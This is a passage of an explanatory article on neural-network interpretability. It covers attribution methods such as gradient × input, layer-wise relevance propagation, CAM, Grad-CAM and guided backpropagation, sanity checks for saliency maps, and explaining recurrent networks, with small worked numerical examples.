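# Explaining neural networks of different architectures, and the difficulty of forming useful hypotheses about them

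## What is being explained, and what counts as a hypothesis about a network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Training changes these constants a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. The people who build a network choose its general shape and its training data, but nobody writes down the steps by which the finished network turns a photograph into the label "rooster". Interpretability is the field that tries to work out those steps afterwards. Networks of realistic size have too many constants to understand by reading them directly. VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, has 138 million constants and performs about 15.5 billion elementary operations on one small picture, according to *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues,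 2022).

### The parts of a network

The basic unit is the *neuron*. It multiplies each of its inputs by a constant, the *weight* of that connection, adds up the products together with one more constant, the *bias*, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function σ:

$$x_k = \sigma\Big(\sum_j x_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

Here $w_{jk}$ is the weight from neuron j to neuron k, and the result $x_k$ is the *activation* of neuron k. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The *gradient* of the output with respect to some number is the rate at which the output changes as that number changes slightly. If the gradient is 3, raising the number by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03.

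Architectures differ in how they arrange these sums. A *convolution* applies one small set of weights at every position of the input, so that the same pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs:

$$y_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_m w_m x_{i+m} + b\Big)$$

A *recurrence* processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a *hidden state* h from each step to the next. With W and U as tables of weights, the update is

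$$h_t = \sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

A *gate* is a value that the network computes from its input and then uses to multiply another value, the *signal* s:

$$y = g \cdot s, \qquad g = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W x + b)$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1, so a gate near 0 blocks the signal and a gate near 1 lets it through. The best-known gated network is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network in which one gate controls how much new information enters the memory and another controls how much of the old memory is kept. Some multipliers in a gated network change with the input, whereas every multiplier in a convolution or a plain recurrence is a weight that stays fixed once training ends.

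### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose a network takes in a film review and outputs a score for "positive". Someone who asks why it gave that score may want any of three explanations.

They may want an *attribution*, which scores how much each word of this review contributed to this output. Attributions take little compute and apply to individual cases, so they are useful for debugging. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), points out that attributions indicate which inputs mattered but not how the network used them.

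Or they may want a *description* of what some component responds to across many reviews. The simplest way is to collect the inputs on which a neuron is most active and look for what they have in common, but this is easy to do badly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the procedure gives plausible descriptions even for arbitrarily chosen combinations of neurons. It also cites an experiment on the language model BERT in which human annotators assigned very different meanings to the same combination, depending on which collection of text the examples came from.

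The remaining option is an *intervention*: change a component and measure what happens to the output. Barez and colleagues write the effect of a set of components S on an input x as

$$s(S,x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})\big)$$

where f is the network, M is some measure of the behaviour of interest, and the second term comes from a run in which the experimenter has overwritten the activations of S with a reference value $\tilde h$, such as zero or an average. When the purpose is to remove the component's contribution, researchers speak of *ablation*. If the behaviour collapses, S was necessary for it. Overwriting everything except S tests whether S is sufficient, and measuring unrelated behaviours tests whether the effect is specific. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each result with what happens to randomly chosen components of the same number, since damaging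 any part of a network may do some harm.

Interventions give the most direct evidence about causes, but each one normally requires running the network again. Overwriting an activation can also put the network into a state that never arose in training, where its response may reveal little about how it normally operates.

Evidence for one kind of claim about a network does not necessarily support another kind. For example, a neuron may be highly active on every favourable review even though no later computation depends on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues in statistical terms that a network has no single correct explanation, and asks researchers to state what they are explaining and under which assumptions. Describing observed behaviour, predicting behaviour on new inputs and controlling behaviour are separate tasks, and the best explanation for one may be poor for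 another.

### Gradient × input on a function small enough to check

For a linear function there is little to argue about. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$$

with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, so that the output is 4. The gradient is 3 with respect to the first input and −2 with respect to the second. *Gradient × input* multiplies each gradient by the value of its input, which gives scores of 6 and −2. They add up to 4, exactly the output. The signs make sense as well, since the first input pushed the output up and the second pulled it down. An intervention agrees: setting $x_1$ to zero takes the output from 4 to −2, a drop of 6.

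The gradient alone would give 3 and −2 for every input, even when $x_1$ is zero and contributes nothing. Samek and colleagues consider this a drawback of using the gradient to explain individual decisions, because a feature's score should depend on whether the feature is present as well as on how the model would use it.

If the function has a bias, the scores no longer add up to the output. For $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$, the output is 5, but the two scores still add up to 4. The remaining 1 is the bias, so a method must either leave it out or attribute it to inputs that did not produce it.

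The gradient gives the slope only at the current input, so multiplying it by the whole input value amounts to assuming that the slope stays the same down to an input of all zeros. This is true of a linear function, but in a deep network the slope can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs (researchers call this "shattered gradients"). Samek and colleagues therefore expect noisy scores from any method that relies directly on the gradient.

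### Layer-wise relevance propagation

One response is to explain the network a layer at a time. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which breaks an image classifier's decision into contributions from individual pixels. LRP is now a family of methods that share a common scheme. First the network runs forward, and the program stores every activation. The output score under study then becomes the *relevance* of the output neuron. A backward pass divides this relevance among the neurons of the layer below, according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer down to the input.

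What varies is the rule for dividing. The *epsilon rule* is one of the simplest:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_k)} \, R_k, \qquad z_k = \sum_j x_j w_{jk} + b_k$$

The numerator is neuron j's contribution to the sum inside neuron k. The denominator is that whole sum plus a small stabilising constant ε. Neuron j therefore receives a share of k's relevance in proportion to its contribution, and its total relevance is the sum of the shares from all the neurons above it.

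To illustrate the rule, suppose a network has two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases, and its inputs are again $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. The first hidden neuron computes $3x_1 - 2x_2 = 4$, the second computes $-x_1 + 3x_2 = 1$, and the output is the first activation plus twice the second, which is 6. With ε set to zero, the hidden neurons receive relevances of 4 and 2. The first passes 6 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$. The second passes −4 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$. The inputs therefore receive scores of 2 and 4, which still sum to 6.

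That the total survives each step is the property of *conservation*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states it for every layer ℓ as

$$\sum_{i \in \mathrm{in}(\ell)} R_i = \sum_{j \in \mathrm{out}(\ell)} R_j$$

and since the process starts from the output score, the input scores must add up to that score. Conservation is a useful check on the bookkeeping and weak evidence of anything more. It fixes the total and leaves the division open. Samek and colleagues list a "flat" rule that gives every neuron below an equal share regardless of its activation or weight; this also conserves relevance, and they suggest it for lowering the resolution of an image's relevance map, or for showing which region of the image a neuron draws on without picking out the features in that region that contributed. The property they want from a good explanation is *faithfulness*, a match between the scores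 and what the network actually computes, and conservation does not guarantee it.

The constant ε limits the size of the scores when contributions nearly cancel. If two contributions of 5 and −4.99 add up to 0.01, a neuron with relevance 1 would pass down scores of 500 and −499. With ε = 0.1, the scores shrink to about 45.5 and −45.4. However, some relevance is lost. Applying ε = 0.1 at both layers of the small network above gives input scores of roughly 2.18 and 3.45, which add up to 5.63 instead of 6. The second hidden neuron loses the larger fraction of its relevance because its sum is smaller. Choosing ε is a matter of judgement. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used a relatively large value, 0.1, and obtained smoother scores, while Samek and colleagues used 0.001 for an LSTM.

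Gradient × input gives the same answer as LRP on the small network when ε is zero. The gradients are 1 and 4, the inputs are 2 and 1, and the products are 2 and 4. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that the two methods coincide when all the activation functions are piecewise linear, as the ReLU is, and LRP's denominators include the biases. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the epsilon rule is equivalent to computing a gradient in which the slope of each activation function is replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For an active ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1. For the tanh function, common in LSTMs, they can differ widely. At an input of 2, the ratio is about 0.48 and the slope is about 0.07.

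So in a plain ReLU network, the simplest form of LRP is just another way to compute gradient × input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) prefers the gradient form where the two agree, because it needs no division and therefore no arbitrary ε. Any advantage of LRP must come from the freedom to use other rules in other layers.

### From a vague claim to a useful hypothesis

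Attribution scores describe one decision, but a claim about the network has to cover more. A *useful hypothesis* is a claim about a network that could turn out false and that predicts the network's behaviour in cases nobody has examined yet. "This neuron detects sentiment" falls short of that standard, as the history of one particular neuron shows.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in a corpus of 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained simple classifiers to judge sentiment from the network's final state, and noticed that the classifiers relied mostly on one unit. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of film reviews from the IMDB collection correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. They concluded that the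 unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained. When they fixed the unit at +1 while the model generated text, the samples were mostly favourable, and when they fixed it at −1, the samples were mostly unfavourable.

Using the same trained model, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs. On a standard set of film-review sentences, accuracy was 91.76% with every unit, 91.87% without the sentiment unit, and 88.52% with that unit alone. Classifiers built on 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than the one built on the sentiment unit alone. Information about sentiment was spread widely across the units. This is consistent with the near-tie that Radford and colleagues had found on IMDB, because one unit can predict sentiment well while many others jointly predict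 it just as well.

The two results are compatible because saying that the unit "detects" sentiment can mean several things. The unit's value predicts sentiment, but the classifier does not need the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest's ablation cannot show whether the language model relies on the unit when generating text, because they removed the unit from the classifier and left the language model intact. The fixed-value experiment of Radford and colleagues tests this more directly, though a few printed samples are weak evidence.

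A sharper version might predict what happens when the model continues the openings of favourable reviews with one unit held at −1. Readers who do not know which unit was held will label more of the continuations negative if it was the sentiment unit than if it was a randomly chosen one. If the two rates are equal, the hypothesis is false. This version specifies a component, an input, a predicted change and a result that would refute it.

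Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show the same progression by rewriting a single claim in steps. They begin with the statement that neurons selective for particular features are "the foundation" of a network's function, which no experiment could contradict. Predicting that such neurons exist is testable but weak, because they might exist and do nothing. Predicting that ablating them lowers accuracy is better. The strongest version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis that the network relies on combinations of neurons, in which case removing the right combination should do more damage than removing single neurons. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2023) later gave a reason to take the rival seriously.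 It found, in a range of language models, that a single direction in activation space (a weighted combination of neurons) captures most of sentiment, and confirmed by intervention that this direction affects the output.

A prediction also needs a test that could show it is wrong. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) borrows the idea of a *severe test* from the philosophy of science, which here means judging a method by how likely it is to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent when it is. A method that finds a convincing "sentiment neuron" in an untrained network fails this standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also requires the component to be stable enough for a second experiment to find it again.

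Radford and colleagues came across that unit while inspecting the classifier's weights, not while testing a claim about it. *Exploratory analysis* of this kind looks for patterns in a network that suggest a claim, without starting from one. *Confirmatory analysis* tests a claim with a procedure fixed before the results are seen. Sharkey and colleagues treat every description of a component as a hypothesis until someone has validated it. By that standard, most descriptions drawn from highly activating examples are exploratory.

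### Why the architecture matters

Methods for explaining networks also make assumptions about them. The epsilon rule in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides relevance among inputs in proportion to their contributions to a weighted sum, so it assumes that the layer computes one. Other LRP rules, popular for convolutional networks, assume that inputs are zero or positive, which holds for ReLU outputs but can fail for raw pixel values.

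Multiplication breaks the pattern more thoroughly. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with inputs 2 and 3, the output is 6 and the gradients are 3 and 2, so gradient × input gives each input a score of 6, for a total of 12. Setting either input to zero removes the entire output, so each score matches an ablation, but the total counts the output twice. A gate multiplies a signal in the same way. Any rule that restores the correct total must divide the credit between the gate and the signal, and how it does so depends on an assumption about what the gate does in the network, which may be wrong.

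## How are explanation methods fitted to convolutional networks?

Gradient × input and the epsilon rule treat a convolutional network like any other stack of weighted sums, without using the structure specific to convolution. A convolution reuses its weights across the image, so its outputs form a *feature map*, a grid of activations that shows where one pattern occurs. A layer usually has many such maps, and the top-left cell of each corresponds to the top-left part of the image. Someone who knows how much each map matters to the output can therefore use the maps to see where the important patterns are.

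Many image classifiers lose this ordering near the output. VGG-16, for example, ends in *fully connected* layers, where every neuron has a separate weight for every activation in the layer below and the activations no longer form a grid. The methods below, which date from 2013 to 2019, differ mainly in how they trace the class score back to the grid or to the pixels.

### Class activation mapping

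Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, shortened the path between the maps and the score. They replaced the fully connected layers with *global average pooling*, which reduces each feature map to its average, followed by a single layer of weights that combines the averages into a score for each class. Let $a_k(p)$ be the activation of map k at grid position p, and $v_{kc}$ the weight from map k to class c. Leaving out a constant factor from the averaging, the class score is

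$$\mathrm{score}_c = \sum_k v_{kc} \Big(\sum_p a_k(p)\Big) = \sum_p \Big(\sum_k v_{kc}\, a_k(p)\Big)$$

The two sums can change places because everything here is addition. The inner sum on the right is the *class activation map* (CAM):

$$\mathrm{CAM}_c(p) = \sum_k v_{kc}\, a_k(p)$$

Zhou and colleagues set the output bias to zero, so the map's cells add up to the class score and conservation holds exactly. However, the scores belong to cells of the last convolutional layer. Enlarging the map to the size of the image assumes that each cell depends only on the pixels directly beneath it, but a cell deep in the network also depends on a wide area around them.

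Zhou and colleagues had to modify and retrain each network, which raised the share of ImageNet photographs that VGG misclassified from 31.2% to 33.4%. For the older AlexNet, the share rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. Strictly speaking, the map explains the modified network, not the original.

To test the maps, they drew a box around the largest region above 20% of each map's maximum and compared it with boxes that people had drawn around the object. Their best network, which was trained without any boxes, failed to give both the right class and a good box within five guesses on 43.0% of images. Maps based on the plain gradient failed on 50.55%. These results are good evidence that the maps find objects, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water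 and do badly on this test.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for a special architecture by estimating the weight of each map from gradients. With $A^k$ as feature map k, $y^c$ as the score for class c and Z as the number of cells, the method computes

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

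The gradient passes through whatever layers lie between the feature maps and the score, so Grad-CAM works on an unmodified VGG-16 and also on networks that caption images or answer questions about them.

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two feature maps, with these activations:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

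Suppose also that the gradients of the class score with respect to them are

$$G^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The averages of the gradients give weights of 1 and −0.5. The weighted sum and the final map are then

$$1 \cdot A^1 - 0.5 \cdot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1.5 \\ -1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L^c = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

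The top-right cell receives 1.5 although both of its gradients are zero, so a small change there would not affect the score. Multiplying gradients by activations cell by cell would give it 0. Averaging the gradients treats a pattern as equally important wherever it occurs. This is true by construction in the architecture of Zhou and colleagues, where Grad-CAM's weights match theirs up to a constant, but it is only an approximation in a network with fully connected layers.

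The ReLU also discards the evidence against the class in the bottom-left cell, so the map's values no longer sum to any particular quantity. Selvaraju and colleagues used it because they wanted only regions that support the class, and in one comparison leaving it out raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%.

The Grad-CAM paper also tested faithfulness more directly by covering patches of an image and measuring how the class score changed. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM map was 0.254, against 0.208 for CAM. Grad-CAM does better, but its correlation is still low, and the map and the patch test rank much of the image differently.

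Even so, the maps can suggest a hypothesis worth testing. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. It scored 82% on test images, and the Grad-CAM maps concentrated on faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, a retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set. This improvement would be expected if the first network had relied on gender, though more varied training pictures might have helped for other reasons.

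Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer. The last one in VGG-16 has a 14 × 14 grid for a 224 × 224 pixel image, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. This resolution may be enough to find a cat but not to show whether its stripes mattered. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their neurons respond to small local patterns that many classes share. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps located the object progressively worse as they moved to earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16.

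### Sending a signal back through rectified units

Other methods keep the full resolution by carrying a signal back to the pixels. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) proposed *deconvolution*, which runs the network's operations in reverse to show what input pattern caused a given activation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) pointed out that deconvolution is equivalent to computing a gradient, except at the ReLUs.

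The gradient lets a signal through a ReLU only if the unit was active on the forward pass. Deconvolution ignores the forward pass and instead blocks negative signals, on the reasoning that activations after a ReLU are never negative and a reconstruction of them should not be either. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, imposed both conditions at once and called the result *guided backpropagation*. In the notation of *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), with x as the input to the ReLU and R as the signal arriving from above, the three rules are

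$$\text{gradient: } \mathbb{1}_{x>0}\, R \qquad \text{deconvolution: } \max(0, R) \qquad \text{guided: } \max(0, \mathbb{1}_{x>0}\, R)$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{x>0}$ is 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The following table applies them to four units.

| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
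| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues wanted to visualise what the higher layers of a network had learned, and guided backpropagation gave much sharper pictures of this than either of the other rules. However, it omits evidence needed to explain a decision. In the second row, the unit is active and lowers the class score, so the gradient is −3, but guided backpropagation discards this value. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not compute a true gradient.

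Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced almost identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a picture containing both. They proposed *Guided Grad-CAM*, which multiplies the guided map by the coarse Grad-CAM map to make the detailed map specific to the class. In their study, 43 online workers looked at maps of pictures with two kinds of object and said which kind each map depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone.

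### Why LRP changes its rule with depth

Layer-wise relevance propagation also assigns relevance scores to pixels, but for image classifiers it usually applies different rules at different depths. Samek and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers near the output, where signed scores are still fairly reliable and the ε term removes relevance from neurons whose contributions nearly cancel.

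Lower down, many convolutional layers lie between a neuron and the output, and it becomes hard to say whether one pixel helped or hurt. Samek and colleagues consider it more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels, and they do this by favouring positive contributions. The *gamma rule* increases every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing the relevance:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_l x_l\,(w_{lk} + \gamma w_{lk}^+)}\,R_k$$

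Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the lower sum includes the bias. Suppose two active neurons contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron with relevance 2, and there is no bias. With γ = 0, they receive relevance scores of 3 and −1. With γ = 1, the positive contribution counts as 6, and they receive 2.4 and −0.4. As γ grows, the scores approach 2 and 0. This limit is the α1β0 rule, which passes relevance only along positive contributions. All of these versions conserve relevance, but the second neuron's score ranges from −1 to 0 depending on the version.

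Both rules assume that activations are zero or positive, so the first layer needs something else. Pixels have a lowest value l and a highest value h, and zero has no special status between them. The *$z^B$ rule* replaces the contribution $x_i w_{ij}$ with

$$x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$$

where $w^-$ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. This measures a pixel from the bottom of its range when its weight is positive and from the top when its weight is negative, so the contribution can never be negative.

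The recipe also has a theoretical justification. Samek and colleagues show that many of these rules amount to approximating a neuron's relevance by a straight line around some reference point. The basic rule, with ε = 0, places that point at activations of zero, far from anything the network normally produces. The epsilon rule moves it towards the actual activations, and the gamma rule places it relatively close to them, where the neuron just switches off. But the theory doesn't settle which rules to use for a given network. Samek and colleagues report that the epsilon rule worked well on a convolutional network for text, and that α1β0 in every convolutional layer did better than a mixture of rules on a network that answers questions about images. They suggest choosing the rules by measured quality where a measure exists, so the choice depends on how good the measure is.

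### Pooling, normalisation and skip connections

*Max-pooling* shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest activation in each small block. LRP usually gives all the relevance to that activation, which is also where the gradient goes. Binder, Weber and colleagues instead divide the relevance in proportion to the squared activations in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022). In a block containing 3, 1 and two zeros, the largest activation then gets 90%. Neither choice matches the effect of an ablation very well. If the two largest activations are 3.0 and 2.9, removing the largest lowers the output by only 0.1. Deconvolution depends more heavily on max-pooling because it needs a record of which position held the largest activation in each block. Springenberg and colleagues found that deconvolution failed without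 that record, while guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without it. Average pooling raises no new problem because it is a weighted sum with equal weights.

*Batch normalisation* rescales activations during training to keep them in a convenient range. Once training ends, it subtracts a fixed mean m, divides by a fixed spread s, multiplies by a constant a and adds a constant c. It can therefore disappear into the convolution before it:

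$$w' = \frac{a\,w}{s}, \qquad b' = \frac{a\,(b - m)}{s} + c$$

Samek and colleagues make this substitution before running LRP, so no separate rule is necessary.

A *skip connection* copies a layer's input h past one or more layers and adds it to their output g(h), giving h + g(h). Networks with many skip connections are called residual networks, or ResNets. The gradient needs no adjustment, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. LRP has to divide relevance between the copy and the computed part. The epsilon rule covers this case, since addition is a weighted sum in which both weights are 1. If the copy is 3 and the computed part is 1, the copy gets three quarters of the relevance. If the computed part is −2.9 instead, the two nearly cancel, and the difficulty with such contributions returns.

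### Do the maps depend on the trained network?

By 2018 many methods could produce convincing visual explanations, but there was little agreement on how to choose among them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed as a minimal requirement that a *saliency map* (an attribution drawn as an image) should change when the network's learned weights change.

They tested this in two ways. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and compared each new map with the original. They also randomised individual layers on their own. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network performs at chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network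 that learned the true labels. The experiments used Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, no matter how many layers were randomized. With shuffled labels, the guided maps looked different but still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit, and a person could easily have mistaken them for a real explanation.

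Gradient × input and *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the actual one, gave mixed results. The signs of their scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the outline of the bird in the test image remained visible, because both methods multiply by the input, which contains the bird.

The guided maps also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and requires no training. Adebayo and colleagues attribute part of the resemblance to convolution itself. They analysed a network with one 3 × 3 convolution, a ReLU and a sum, in which the gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region but changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map even if the weights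 are random.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in this experiment that had kept the guided maps identical when early layers were randomised. The method is still flawed after the correction, because in their own runs the maps stayed the same when they randomised the last layer, which decides the class. They found the same problem in several forms of LRP, including α1β0, and gave a mathematical reason for it.

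The α1β0 rule passes relevance down a layer by multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose that, in every layer, the first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second neuron passes on 40% and 60%. One class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and another starts with all of it on the second. After one layer, the first neuron below holds 0.7 for one class and 0.4 for the other. After two layers the values are 0.61 and 0.52, and after three they are 0.583 and 0.556. Each class's total relevance stays at 1, as conservation requires, but the difference between the classes shrinks toward zero. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of such matrices converge in this way under mild conditions. On VGG-16, their α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable.

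Changing the rule with depth helps only partly. With the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and α1β0 in the convolutional layers, the VGG-16 maps changed when the weights were randomised, but mostly because whole regions became brighter or dimmer. On ResNet-50 the convergence remained. The methods that avoided it, the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, both retain negative relevance. The basic rule is equivalent to gradient × input in these networks, while DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative parts mix.

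### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounded the earlier result, so an unchanged map may not mean a bad method. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a map of a trained network ought to highlight it, and a map of a random network may well do the same. They built tasks to avoid this problem. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso on the trained network and both objects on a random one. Their evidence is mainly example maps, but these are enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

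Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop LRP, object to the measurement. Adebayo and colleagues had compared maps partly by *structural similarity*, a score that contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero and therefore a very low similarity, which counts as a pass. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the test favours them for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

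They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when a network's weights are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, whatever the weights above, so the map should still mark the lake as irrelevant. Skip connections also limit the effect of randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after remained clearly correlated, because the skip connections carried activations past that layer. A map that changed completely would therefore misrepresent how much the network had changed.

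Their own comparison covered parts of each image with a blurred copy and checked whether the maps predicted the drop in the class score. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. This nearly reverses the ranking from randomisation. Another kind of test, cited by Sixt and colleagues, removed the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the network from scratch. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did equally badly in it, and both did worse than a random choice of pixels.

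These results are easier to reconcile if the tests measure different things. A map can mark the parts of an image that the network relies on and still fail to show why it chose "cat" over "dog". Covering the animal would lower the score for either class, so an occlusion test on the predicted class may not detect this failure. For explaining why a network chose one class over another, the evidence favours Grad-CAM, or a method that keeps negative relevance, over guided backpropagation or α1β0.

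*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that maps from methods with altered backward rules represent the input information used in a decision and should not be read as importance scores. It accepts that these methods often ignore changes in the weights, but notes that they have also helped to detect spurious correlations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces the failure of guided backpropagation to a hidden choice, the altered rule, which a paper should report before anyone interprets its maps. It also lists occlusion among the methods that can mislead by feeding a network images unlike those it was trained on. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to reduce that risk, but their ranking still depends on how the network responds to altered images.

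## What changes when a network carries a state through time?

A convolutional network has a fixed number of layers between the image and the class score. In a recurrent network the number depends on the input, because the network applies the same update once for every word. After three words, the hidden state is

$$h_3 = \sigma\big(Wx_3 + U\,\sigma(Wx_2 + U\,\sigma(Wx_1 + Uh_0 + b) + b) + b\big)$$

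Researchers call this way of writing the network *unrolling*. The unrolled network is an ordinary deep network with one layer per time step, except that all the layers share their weights and each one receives a new input. Methods for feed-forward networks, which have no recurrence, can then run on it. Gradient × input multiplies the slopes along the chain from the output back to each word. LRP divides the relevance of $h_3$ between $x_3$ and $h_2$, then divides $h_2$'s share between $x_2$ and $h_1$, and so on. Text networks represent a word as a list of numbers, its *embedding*, so a word's score is the sum of the scores of those numbers.

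Scoring every input doesn't explain the hidden state. Suppose a restaurant review opens with "delicious", which gets a high score when the network classifies the review 150 words later. Something in the hidden state must have preserved the word's effect through 150 updates. You can't tell from the score what that was, or whether "superb" would have changed the state in the same way.

### Forgetting and saturation

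Long chains also make low scores ambiguous. Take a state with a single number and the update

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

Each step multiplies everything already in the state by 0.9, so an input that arrived k steps ago contributes $0.9^k$ times its original value, or about 12% after 20 steps. At that point, gradient × input gives an input of 1 a score of 0.12, and removing the input lowers the state by the same amount. The score is low because most of the input's contribution to the state has decayed.

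A gradient can also vanish while the input still determines the state. Consider

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

starting from zero, with a first input of 1 and zeros afterwards. The state rises to 0.76, then 0.91, and settles near 0.96. Without the first input it would have stayed at zero, and with a first input of −1 it would have settled near −0.96. But tanh is almost flat at these values (the unit is *saturated*), so each further step multiplies the gradient by about 0.17. Twenty steps later the gradient is below $10^{-15}$, and gradient × input gives essentially no credit to the only input that mattered.

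The epsilon rule handles this case well. The later inputs are zero, so with ε at zero every step passes all the relevance back to the previous state, and the first input receives the full 0.96. But the rule can overstate an input's effect. If an input of 0.5 arrives once the state has settled, it supplies 0.5 of a sum of about 2.4 and gets a score of 0.20, although removing it would lower the state by only 0.03. A low gradient score at long range may mean that the network has lost the word or that a unit has saturated, and an ablation can distinguish the two.

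### Do the rankings of methods carry over?

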